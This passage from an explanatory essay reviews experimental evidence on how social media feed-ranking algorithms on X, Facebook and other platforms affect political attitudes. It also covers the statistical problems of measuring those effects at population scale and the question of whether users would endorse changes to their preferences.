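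Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.04 to 0.21. If opinions follow a bell curve, this shift would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

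The effects of switching on and switching off are probably not equal and opposite. If they were, they would add up to zero, but the estimates add up to 0.14, nearly three times the standard error that the published figures imply. This test is needed because one significant result and one insignificant result do not establish an asymmetry on their own.

Neither switch had a significant effect on partisanship or on affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other), even though people on the ranked feed changed their views on Ukraine and Trump's legal troubles. These shifts seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

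### Why the effect might outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the follow graph, the network of who follows whom. Suppose Mara switches to X's ranked feed, sees a post by a conservative activist she has never heard of, and follows the activist. If she later goes back to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will appear there too.

The researchers wanted to see what the algorithm promoted, so they offered participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their ranked and chronological feeds. Activists wrote 27 percent of the posts in the ranked feed and 22 percent of those in the chronological one. News organisations wrote 11 percent and 27 percent, respectively. Conservative posts made up 17 percent of the ranked feed and 15 percent of the chronological one. Liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones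 in both feeds, and their share rose by less in the ranked feed.

The researchers also looked up the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed, a difference of 3.7 percentage points (interval 0.5 to 7.0). The switch did not significantly change how many liberal accounts or news outlets they followed. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed.

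The new follows also changed the chronological feed. After the experiment, the share of posts by conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) for people who had been switched to the ranked feed than for people who had not.

This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the change in attitudes. The 3.7-point difference comes from a sample of 556 and amounts to about ten people. The figures on later feeds come from the 599 participants who ran the extension at the end, most of whom had started on the ranked feed. The experiment didn't randomise whom people followed, so it can't show how much of the change in attitudes came through the new accounts. Opinions can also persist by themselves after the feed that shaped them changes.

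No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again before answering the survey. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release about the study, therefore relies on an inference from two different groups of people when it describes the effects as "shown to persist even after users return to a chronological feed". Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that they had expected some effect on attitudes, but not such a clearly one-directional one.

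### Compliance, dropouts and two kinds of user

About 85 percent of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the browser extension measured 89 percent compliance among those who ran it. The main estimates compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it, which tends to understate the effect of using it. Estimates that correct for this were very similar.

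Dropouts could have created a false effect, for instance if liberals assigned to the ranked feed had quit the study more often than conservatives. The dropout rate was 22.7 percent among participants who had to switch feeds and 20.9 percent among those who did not. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted the results and concluded that it does not explain them.

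The asymmetry is harder to interpret because people had chosen their original feed themselves, and the researchers randomised only the feed they used during the experiment. Those who started on the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The experiment therefore measured the effect of switching the algorithmic feed on in one kind of user and off in another. Perhaps people who choose a chronological feed respond more strongly to a change.

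Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's recorded characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that the groups may still differ in unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control. Because the ranked feed is the default, many of the people on the chronological feed had probably used the ranked one before, so they may have been returning to the algorithm during the seven weeks rather than encountering it for the first time.

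### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested only the equivalent of switching the algorithm off. They worked with Meta during the 2020 US election and had a much larger sample, which Princeton's school of public affairs puts at 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). For three months, some of these users got a chronological feed and the rest kept the usual ranked one.

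The change led people to spend much less time on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that it also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

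Critics later pointed out that the ranked feed had changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Facebook dataset and found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent during a period that overlapped with the experiment. According to LSE, a 2024 editorial in *Science*, which had published the experiment, argued that the temporary changes had likely influenced the results.

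Guess and colleagues found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but the emergency changes may account for part of that gap. If the chronological share is set at 100, the ranked share is about 59. If the emergency changes had reduced the ranked share by 24 percent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, and the gap would have been only 22 percent. This correction is rough because most of the drop came partway through the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. Still, it suggests that Facebook's usual ranking protected people from misinformation less than the study implied.

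The consequences for attitudes are less clear, because Bagchi and colleagues had no data on attitudes. Facebook's normal ranked feed may have influenced people in ways that the emergency version did not, in which case the experiment would not have detected that influence.

Two other experiments from the same collaboration also found no effect on attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for a group of Facebook users, and none of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, July 2026) reports the other experiment. For three months, half of nearly 16,000 participants stopped getting posts from sources that had repeatedly published falsehoods. Their exposure to such sources fell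 by about 70 percent, but none of the ten outcomes on each platform changed.

The treatment was small, however. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the computer scientist Marian-Andrei Rizoiu notes that the treatment removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day, and that the emergency measures had already cleaned up those feeds. Heavy consumers of such content did not change either, but the estimates for them were less precise.

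### Changing the ranking from outside

Researchers can also use a browser extension, like the ones in the search experiments, to rerank a feed without the platform's cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the study in 2025. Their extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. It flagged posts with at least four of them.

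The study consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it added flagged posts that matched the participant's politics. The treatment began after three days without changes and lasted a week. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), in short questions inside the feed and in a survey afterwards. The table gives the effects in degrees, with 95 percent intervals.

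| When people answered | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| After the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| While using the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |

All four effects have the expected sign, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but two of the intervals almost reach zero. Piccardi and colleagues equate the effects measured after the experiment with at least three years of the rise in affective polarisation in the United States. That comparison makes the effects sound durable, but nobody checked whether they lasted. The treatments also changed how angry and sad people felt while using the feed, but not the emotions they reported afterwards.

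The participants had at least some politics in their feeds and agreed to use X daily in a web browser. Among them, this kind of post affected feelings towards the other party. The experiment doesn't show that X's algorithm makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would, because both control groups used X's own ranking.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. The first alternative promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts, the second did the same and also demoted insults and outrage, and the third added news from 95 credible sources. The fourth replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the parties, and the fifth replaced some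 with ones that a language model predicted both sides would value.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, a result significant at the 5 percent level. The gap in warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. The two most effective alternatives, adding news and demoting outrage, had effects of 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations. Time spent on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes.

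The effects were small, and only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly. One of those changes was a slight worsening of people's reported experiences on the platforms. The final survey drew only 3,739 responses, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between the groups. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds, which probably made the effects smaller.

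Research on YouTube has found smaller effects. In 2025, N. Liu and co-authors published experiments and reported in the title that short exposure to "filter-bubble" recommendations had "limited polarization effects". Stray and colleagues group these experiments with laboratory studies on simulated platforms, which they consider inconclusive and possibly a poor guide to real use. A brief session with unfamiliar recommendations is a weaker test than months of using one's own account.

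### Why the results differ

The length of the experiments alone does not explain why their results differ. A week of reranking on X changed people's feelings towards the other party, but three months of a chronological feed on Facebook did not.

The treatments differed more than their durations did. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts by the feature they thought would cause hostility and cut exposure to those posts by 91 percent. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel each other out. On Facebook, it increased untrustworthy content but reduced incivility. It also made people spend less time there, and Iyer notes that they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. The experiment therefore partly compared Facebook's algorithm with those of its competitors.

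The chronological feed used as a baseline also differs between platforms. On X, it contains posts from the accounts a person chose to follow. Facebook had long relied on ranking to sort through posts from friends, pages and groups, and *What can we learn from the first studies*, a critic's article in Tech Policy Press, argues that such a collection was never meant to be shown in chronological order. The friends of people on the chronological feed also still had ranked feeds, which influenced what they shared.

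Politics is much more prominent on X than on Facebook. About half of the posts in the X experiment were political. On Facebook in 2020, posts linking to political news made up 3.9 percent of what American adults saw, according to Iyer. That is a narrower category, but the difference is still large. The ranked feed on X in 2023 also favoured conservative posts, so it could push opinion in one direction. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might change just as many minds without shifting the average opinion.

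Results also depend on when an experiment is run. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (October 2026) estimates that a chronological feed would increase engagement in about a third of months, although it reduced engagement in both the Meta and the X experiments. The paper also finds that a chronological feed makes political debate as a whole less segregated, which surveys of individuals could miss.

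Some of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on opinions about current events but, like the Meta study, none on affective polarisation. They suggest that party loyalties are too settled to change in a few weeks. But Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings towards the other party in a week, so these feelings are not completely fixed. Results also depend on when people are asked. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and co-authors asked Twitter users how they felt about each political side after reading individual tweets. Tweets chosen by the ranked feed made them feel worse about the other side than tweets from a chronological feed did. That reaction could fade long before a survey at the end of a three-month study.

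Prior exposure may be the most important difference. Meta's participants had used ranked feeds before the experiment, as had the X users whose algorithm was switched off, and neither group's attitudes changed. Opinions did change among the X users who moved from a chronological feed to the platform's own algorithm, and they were the only group to make that switch. If prior exposure explains the difference, the Meta and X studies agree, since both found that switching off the algorithm didn't change attitudes. But this explanation depends on comparing two self-selected groups on X, and nobody has yet repeated the switch from chronological to ranked on Facebook.

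### Whether any of this is manipulation

Even if the estimate of 0.12 is right, it doesn't show that anyone intended the change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the change may be a by-product of ranking for engagement at a time when the most engaging political posts were conservative. That fits the finding that the average post in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company. This evidence doesn't rule out a political motive at X. To test for one, researchers would have to examine how the company trains and adjusts its ranking model, which they can't do by surveying its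 users.

Pepp and colleagues don't require manipulation to be intentional. On their account, the ranking would be manipulative only if it bypassed people's rational decision-making and existed partly because it did so. The experiment tested neither condition. Some participants may have followed an activist because the activist made good arguments, and others because repetition wore them down. Both would raise the index in the same way.

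There is little evidence on covertness either. Participants in the X experiment knew which feed they were using. Costa writes in the Bocconi University article *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* that they changed their views "without necessarily realizing why", but the *Nature* article reports no measure of what they realized. When Piccardi and colleagues asked their own participants, about 74 percent had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. So a feed can change people's feelings without their knowing how, though these people had agreed to take part in a study.

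Harm is harder still to establish. A shift in someone's view of immigration, in either a conservative or a liberal direction, is not an injury. Replacing professional news with activists' posts could leave people worse informed, but Gauthier and colleagues did not report testing participants' knowledge. They found no significant effect on wellbeing. The philosopher Belén Laspra, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, concludes that the study "does not demonstrate massive manipulation" but does suggest that a feed's design can gradually influence particular attitudes.

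The clearest evidence of intent comes from researchers trying to reduce hostility. Stray and colleagues designed most of their rankings to change how people feel about political opponents, and they did not tell participants which ranking they had. They acknowledge that this raises serious ethical and political questions. Their participants had agreed to an experiment, and many people would approve of its aim. A platform that applied the same ranking to everyone without telling them would have the same intention but not their consent, and the effect could be just as small.

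A null result also doesn't show that a platform has never changed people's opinions. If Facebook's ranked feed changed someone's opinions in 2015 and the change lasted, three months on a chronological feed in 2020 might not reverse it. Guess and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish this case from one in which the ranked feed never affected the person, so its null result is not evidence for or against an earlier effect. A platform could run a better test by randomly assigning new accounts to a chronological or ranked feed before their owners follow anyone, then surveying both groups over several years.

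## From effects on individuals to effects on a population

Even a test on new accounts would change some people's feeds while everyone around them kept the usual feed. Suppose the video app from the railway referendum tries a new ranking model on 1 percent of its 40 million users, and their support for the railway ends up half a percentage point lower than everyone else's. Applying that difference to all 40 million users again gives 200,000 people, but this correctly predicts the effect of a full launch only if the model affects each person as much when everybody has it as when one person in a hundred does.

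### Interference

The new model shows Mara, who is in the trial, an angry clip about the railway's cost, and she reposts it. Her brother, who is not in the trial, sees the repost and turns against the railway too. This is interference, in which one user's treatment affects other users' outcomes. Because the brother counts as untreated, his change of mind makes the treated and untreated groups more alike, so comparing them understates the model's effect.

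Suppose the new model lowers a user's support by 0.5 points through the user's own feed, and by up to 0.3 more through friends, in proportion to the share of friends who have the model. A full launch would lower support by 0.8 points, or by 320,000 people. The trial would measure only 0.5. Giving the model to half of all users would not change this estimate, because both groups would lose 0.15 points through their friends and the difference between them would still be 0.5.

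Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Network experimentation at scale*, describe the system that Facebook built to deal with this problem. The quantity they want is the first of these two, but an ordinary trial that treats a fraction p of users estimates the second:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{all treated}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{none treated}]$$

$$\tau_{\text{unit}}(p) = \mathbb{E}[Y_u \mid u \text{ treated}, p] - \mathbb{E}[Y_u \mid u \text{ untreated}, p]$$

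Interference can also make a trial overstate an effect. Facebook's job listings team tested a ranking that moved up jobs with few applicants, and counted applications to jobs that nobody had yet applied for. Once treated users had applied for those jobs, later applications from untreated users no longer counted, so the untreated group's figure fell. The team measured an increase of 71.8 percent in this trial, but 49.7 percent when it randomised whole commuting zones so that people competing for the same jobs got the same ranking.

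Multiplying the effect per user by the number of users also omits effects on people who don't use the system. For example, someone who has never opened a video app may read a newspaper whose editors choose stories based partly on what does well on the app.

### Creators and news media

A small trial barely affects those editors. Suppose an angry headline gets twice as many views as a calm one under the new model, and the same number under the old. With 1 percent of users in the trial, a news site that switched to angry headlines would gain 1 percent more views, which it would probably never notice. After a full launch, the same switch would double its views. Creators and campaigners would see the same effect, and what they then produced would also reach people with chronological feeds.

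Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the resulting error as

$$\text{Bias}(\rho) = \tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho) - \tau^*$$

where ρ is the share of users in the trial, τ_exp is the effect the trial measures, and τ* is the effect of a full launch after everyone has adapted. Zheng and Zhao work at the games platform Roblox, which redesigned the thumbnails in its recommendations. Trials before the launch found no significant effect, but analyses afterwards found a gain, possibly because creators had by then made new thumbnails to suit the design. The article does not say how large the gain was, and a comparison made after a launch can also pick up whatever else changed at the time.

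The old and new models can also affect each other through their training data, because in most trials each model learns partly from the behaviour of users who were given the other. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias".

Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that research on persuasion misses how ranking affects the supply of information. Ranking rewards some messages, the people who post learn which ones spread, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. If so, the null results of the 2020 Facebook experiments are compatible with serious harm, since the experiments changed what some people saw but not the supply. Munger, a political scientist, goes further, arguing in a newsletter that audience feedback to producers is by far the largest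 effect of social media.

There is good evidence that attention affects how much people produce. Srinivasan (2023) analysed more than two billion Reddit posts from 2005 to 2022 and found that people whose posts went viral more than doubled their output for a month. Most Reddit users are anonymous, which makes money and personal fame less likely explanations. Mummalaneni (2026) reports a field experiment that tested this directly by showing some Twitter users' posts to more people and tracking what those users did next.

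The evidence that ranking changes what people say is weaker. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews research in which some creators say they adjust their work because they think algorithms favour provocative content, but creators can be wrong about algorithms. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that start conversations. Press reports cited in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) say that BuzzFeed's chief executive warned that the update was boosting junk and divisive content, and that it led to more negative political messaging in Poland. The paper models creators as players competing for limited attention. If they reach a point where no creator can gain exposure by changing only their own content, the content they are making shows what the algorithm rewards, whether or not anyone at the platform wanted it.

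### Simulated feedback loops

In a simulation, researchers can give everyone a new system at once and compare the result with a run in which nobody has it. Barlacchi and colleagues did this in their simulated shop by varying how often customers bought from the recommended list, from never to always. They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when nearly all purchases are of a single item.

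When customers relied entirely on recommendations, the average customer's coefficient was 11 to 35 percent lower than when they didn't rely on them at all, depending on the recommender, so individuals spread their purchases more evenly. Across the whole shop, diversity fell under most recommenders, by up to 28 percent. Individual diversity can rise while overall diversity falls. Suppose one listener plays only jazz, another only folk and a third only metal. If a recommender gets them all to split their time between jazz and pop, each listener goes from one genre to two, while the group goes from three to two.

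The most accurate recommender was an exception. It left the shop's overall diversity about the same and made customers' purchases a third less similar to each other, while another recommender made them more than twice as similar.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that customers have no brand loyalty and ignore prices. They also assume a fixed catalogue, so sellers cannot respond to what the recommender promotes, which rules out the effect that Clementson describes. The measure of individual diversity covers only the items a customer has bought, so even someone who buys only vitamins counts as perfectly diverse.

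Experiments on real platforms have produced conflicting results. Barlacchi and colleagues cite one on an online shop that found the same pattern as theirs, in which individuals bought a wider range of products while purchases across all customers became less varied. But they list the Spotify experiment by Holtz and co-authors among studies in which recommendations made listening less diverse over time.

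### How many people a trial needs

Even without interference, most trials are too small to detect effects that would matter in a referendum. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of δ standard deviations at the 5 percent significance level, each of two equal groups needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{\delta^2}$$

people. An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 beyond that for 80 percent of estimates to get there. Detecting 0.1 standard deviations therefore takes about 1,570 people per group, and detecting 0.01 takes about 157,000. In a vote split roughly evenly between yes and no, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so the half-point fall in support for the railway is an effect of 0.01. A researcher would have to ask more than 300,000 people how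 they meant to vote in order to have a good chance of detecting it.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that substantial changes to ranking have typically moved broad measures, such as wellbeing and political attitudes, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. An experiment needs about 6,300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and more to detect a smaller one.

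A small study that finds a significant effect is likely to exaggerate it. Suppose the true effect is 0.02 and many teams each run a trial with 1,570 people per group. The standard error is about 0.036, so an estimate has to be at least 0.07 in either direction to be significant. Only about 9 percent of the teams will get a significant result. The significant estimates with the right sign will average 0.086, more than four times the true effect, and about one significant result in fifteen will have the wrong sign. The average across all the teams would be 0.02, so the exaggeration comes from publishing or noticing only the significant results.

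The same arithmetic is a reason for some caution about the shift of 0.12 in political views on X. Its confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.043, so only an estimate above roughly 0.085 would have been statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.06, a study this precise would produce a significant estimate less than a third of the time, and those significant estimates would average 0.11. A larger repeat could well find a smaller effect, though this doesn't show that 0.12 is too high.

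### Designs for whole populations

Researchers have several ways to get closer to the effect on a whole population, and most of them need a platform's cooperation.

| Design | What it can estimate | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running holdout | The effect on users of having a feature for years, while nearly everyone else has it | The platform |
| Randomised clusters | The effect of treating people together with many of their contacts | The platform, or outsiders who can recruit whole schools or towns |
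| Mass message, with friends tracked | The effect of one message on recipients and on their friends | The platform, with outside records of behaviour |
| Staggered rollout | The effect on whole places, if those still waiting are comparable | The platform sets the timing; outsiders can analyse it |
| National ban or outage | The effect of losing a platform altogether | Governments or accidents cause it; outsiders can analyse it |

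### Twitter's holdout

When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users worldwide on a chronological feed. By 2020 this group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared it with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. For any set of tweets, they calculated

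$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{share of ranked users reached}}{\text{share of chronological users reached}} - 1$$

If a party's tweets reach 3 percent of users with ranked timelines and 2 percent of those with chronological timelines, the tweets' amplification is 50 percent. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, amplification was 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals.

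Yet individual politicians' amplification had no significant relationship with their party. Huszár and colleagues explain that this is possible because politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose two politicians each reach 10 of 100 users with chronological timelines and 20 of 100 users with ranked timelines, an amplification of 100 percent each. If they reach the same 10 chronological users but different ranked users, their joint reach rises from 10 to 40, an amplification of 300 percent. If they reach different chronological users but the same 20 ranked users, their joint reach is 20 in both groups, and the amplification is zero. The average amplification of a party's politicians therefore cannot show how the party's overall reach changed.

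The chronological users still saw tweets that ranked users had shared, so Huszár and colleagues think they probably underestimated the effects of ranking. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve the ranking, so the experiment changed the ranking it was testing. The holdout could not detect changes in what politicians tweeted, because both groups were reading the same politicians, who had had four years to learn which tweets the ranked feed promoted.

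Facebook studied its 2018 feed update by keeping a holdout group on the old feed for six months. It surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general wellbeing between those with the old feed and those with the new one. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations. But people in the holdout group had friends whose feeds had changed, so the comparison may have missed effects that spread between friends.

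### Randomising connected people together

*Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) proposed dividing a social network into clusters of closely connected people and giving everyone in a cluster the same treatment. Ideally, if one person gets a new feed, most of their friends get it too.

Facebook tested a design for Stories, its short-lived posts, that hid most of the emoji replies behind a single button. Viewers sent about 24 percent fewer emoji replies. When Facebook randomised users individually, it detected no change in the emoji replies that authors received, because each author had viewers in both groups. When it randomised clusters of users, the replies authors received fell by 6.4 percent.

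That is still far too low. Every reply sent is received by someone, so if everyone had the new design, replies received would also fall by about 24 percent. The cluster experiment recovered roughly a quarter of the full effect because only about 40 percent of interactions took place within clusters. Larger clusters would contain more interactions, but there would be fewer clusters to compare.

People in a cluster also resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. If clusters have m people whose outcomes have a correlation of r, a trial needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many people as one that randomizes individuals. For clusters of 100 and a correlation of only 0.02, that is about three times as many, so detecting an effect of 0.01 requires about 470,000 people per group.

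*Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014) found in simulations that clustering helps most when social influence is strong and a person's friends tend to know each other. Karrer and colleagues expect that many product changes do not need clustering. LinkedIn uses smaller clusters, built around individual members and their connections. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that a revised method increased the sample size fivefold.

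Randomising clusters of friends captures little of the effect of changes made by a newspaper or a star creator, because their audience is spread across all the clusters. Platforms can randomise creators instead of viewers, and *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) studies how the choice of side affects the error. It cites an earlier result that randomising the scarcer side can reduce the bias from competition.

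### The 61-million-person experiment

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message at the top of their feeds urging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had said they had voted. About 611,000 people got the message without the pictures, and 613,000 got no message. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) compared 6.3 million of these users against public voting records. The message with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.17. The message without pictures had no detectable effect.

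Multiplying 0.39 percent by 60 million gives 234,000 votes. Bond and colleagues put the direct effect at only about 60,000, because they counted no extra votes from users they could not match to a voting record. For each close friend who got the message, a person was about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote, while more distant friends made no detectable difference. The effect of close friends added 280,000 votes, so more than four fifths of the estimated total came through interference.

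These totals are much less certain than the size of the experiment suggests, because their precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, even with millions of people in the larger one. The standard error implies a range of about 9,000 to 110,000 direct votes.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in 2012. They estimated a direct effect of 0.24 points (interval 0.03 to 0.44), with 90,000 direct and 180,000 indirect votes. The direct effect was not significant without an adjustment for past voting. They also separated the effect of the message at the top of the page from that of ordinary feed posts saying that a friend had voted. Only the message at the top had a detectable effect on close friends.

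Both experiments fit the description of stochastic manipulation in one respect, because the message had a tiny chance of changing any one person but changed many people in total. However, the message openly asked people to vote, and neither experiment tested a ranking algorithm.

### Rollouts, bans and outages

Zheng and Zhao recommend launching a new model in stages, including one in which half of the users have it, and checking whether the measured effect grows. This would detect creators adapting, but it would miss the influence of friends in the railway example, where the difference between the groups stays at 0.5 points. To detect that influence, a researcher would have to notice that support was also falling among untreated users.

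If a platform launches in different places at different times, as Facebook did when it spread from college to college, researchers can compare places that have it with places that don't have it yet. This comparison includes effects that spread through local friends and local news. But companies tend to launch first where they expect to do well, so the places may have already differed before the launch.

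When a platform changes everyone's feed on the same day, there is no untreated group. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines three such changes by forecasting what people would have seen without them. It finds that the 2018 update changed the content of feeds the most. Germano and Gómez studied the same update using survey data from Italy and found that political polarisation and extremism rose afterwards. Italy held a general election in March 2018, two months after the update was announced, so the campaign could also explain the rise.

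National bans and outages remove a platform for users, creators and news media at the same time. Researchers can use them to estimate the effect of a platform compared with no platform, but not compared with a chronological feed. Most outages are also too short to change what people want; Facebook's in October 2021 lasted about six hours. Bans last longer, but governments often impose them during political conflicts. When Nepal blocked most large social networks in September 2025, the protests that followed brought down the government within days, so a survey of political attitudes before and after the ban would mostly have measured the effect of the uprising.

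Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025, allows a better comparison between teenagers just below the age limit and those just above it. But many 16-year-olds have friends who are 15, so the ban changes the 16-year-olds' feeds too.

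## Testing whether users endorse the change

Suppose a five-year experiment showed that a music app had made its users like jazz more and a video app had made its users more interested in dieting. Even if the two effects were equally large and came from the same kind of ranking model, most of the music app's users would probably be glad of the change, while many of the video app's users would not. A change that people would reject is a better candidate for manipulation than one they welcome, so a researcher who finds an effect still has to ask people what they think of it. Their answers depend heavily on what the researcher asks and when.

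### Preferences about preferences

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences or about how they change. For example, someone might enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) add that people care about what causes their preferences to change. Mara might be glad to learn to like opera by going with a friend, but resent an app that kept recommending it until she gave in.

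Ashton and Franklin criticise remedies that ignore whether users welcome a change in their preferences, including the penalty on preference shifts proposed by Carroll and colleagues and the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues. A penalty on shifts treats a shift towards jazz and a shift towards dieting alike if they are the same size. It also hinders people who want to change. One of the two writers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and a recommender that had to leave that taste alone would be no help. Ashton and Franklin conclude that causal analysis cannot separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, so a recommender has to learn what its users think of the shifts.

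They are right about that, but the causal work is still necessary, because Mara cannot say whether she welcomes an app's effect on her until somebody has found out what that effect was.

### When more engagement means less welfare

A platform that infers what users want from their behaviour can be wrong even if it is only trying to please them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, compares the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host kindly refills the bowl, but the guest hopes someone will take it away.

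Their model divides a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. On a video app, each video is worth v̄ on average to the reflective side until it has had enough, and each costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each video, the reflective side wants to continue with probability q. But with probability p the video appeals to the impulsive side, and then the user watches the next one automatically. The expected welfare S from a visit and the expected number of videos T are

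$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the videos that the reflective side wants, and the second covers the ones that follow because the user can't stop. If v̄ is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, making the videos more "moreish" (raising p) has these effects:

| Moreishness p | Videos per visit | Welfare per visit |
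|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

The company would see visits get longer until the user suddenly stopped coming. In the last row, the user foresees that a visit would do more harm than good and stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness changes, the level that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no net benefit.

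Moreish videos may also be better, however. If each one is worth 2 + 0.8p, welfare rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 5 as p reaches 0.75. Sessions get longer throughout. Longer sessions therefore accompany higher welfare at first and lower welfare later, and a company that sees only session length cannot tell which part of the range it is in.

The model assumes that the reflective side's preferences are what the person really wants. Researchers can't test that assumption with data on visits. They have to ask people, or see what people do when given a chance to restrain themselves.

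### Asking about posts and values

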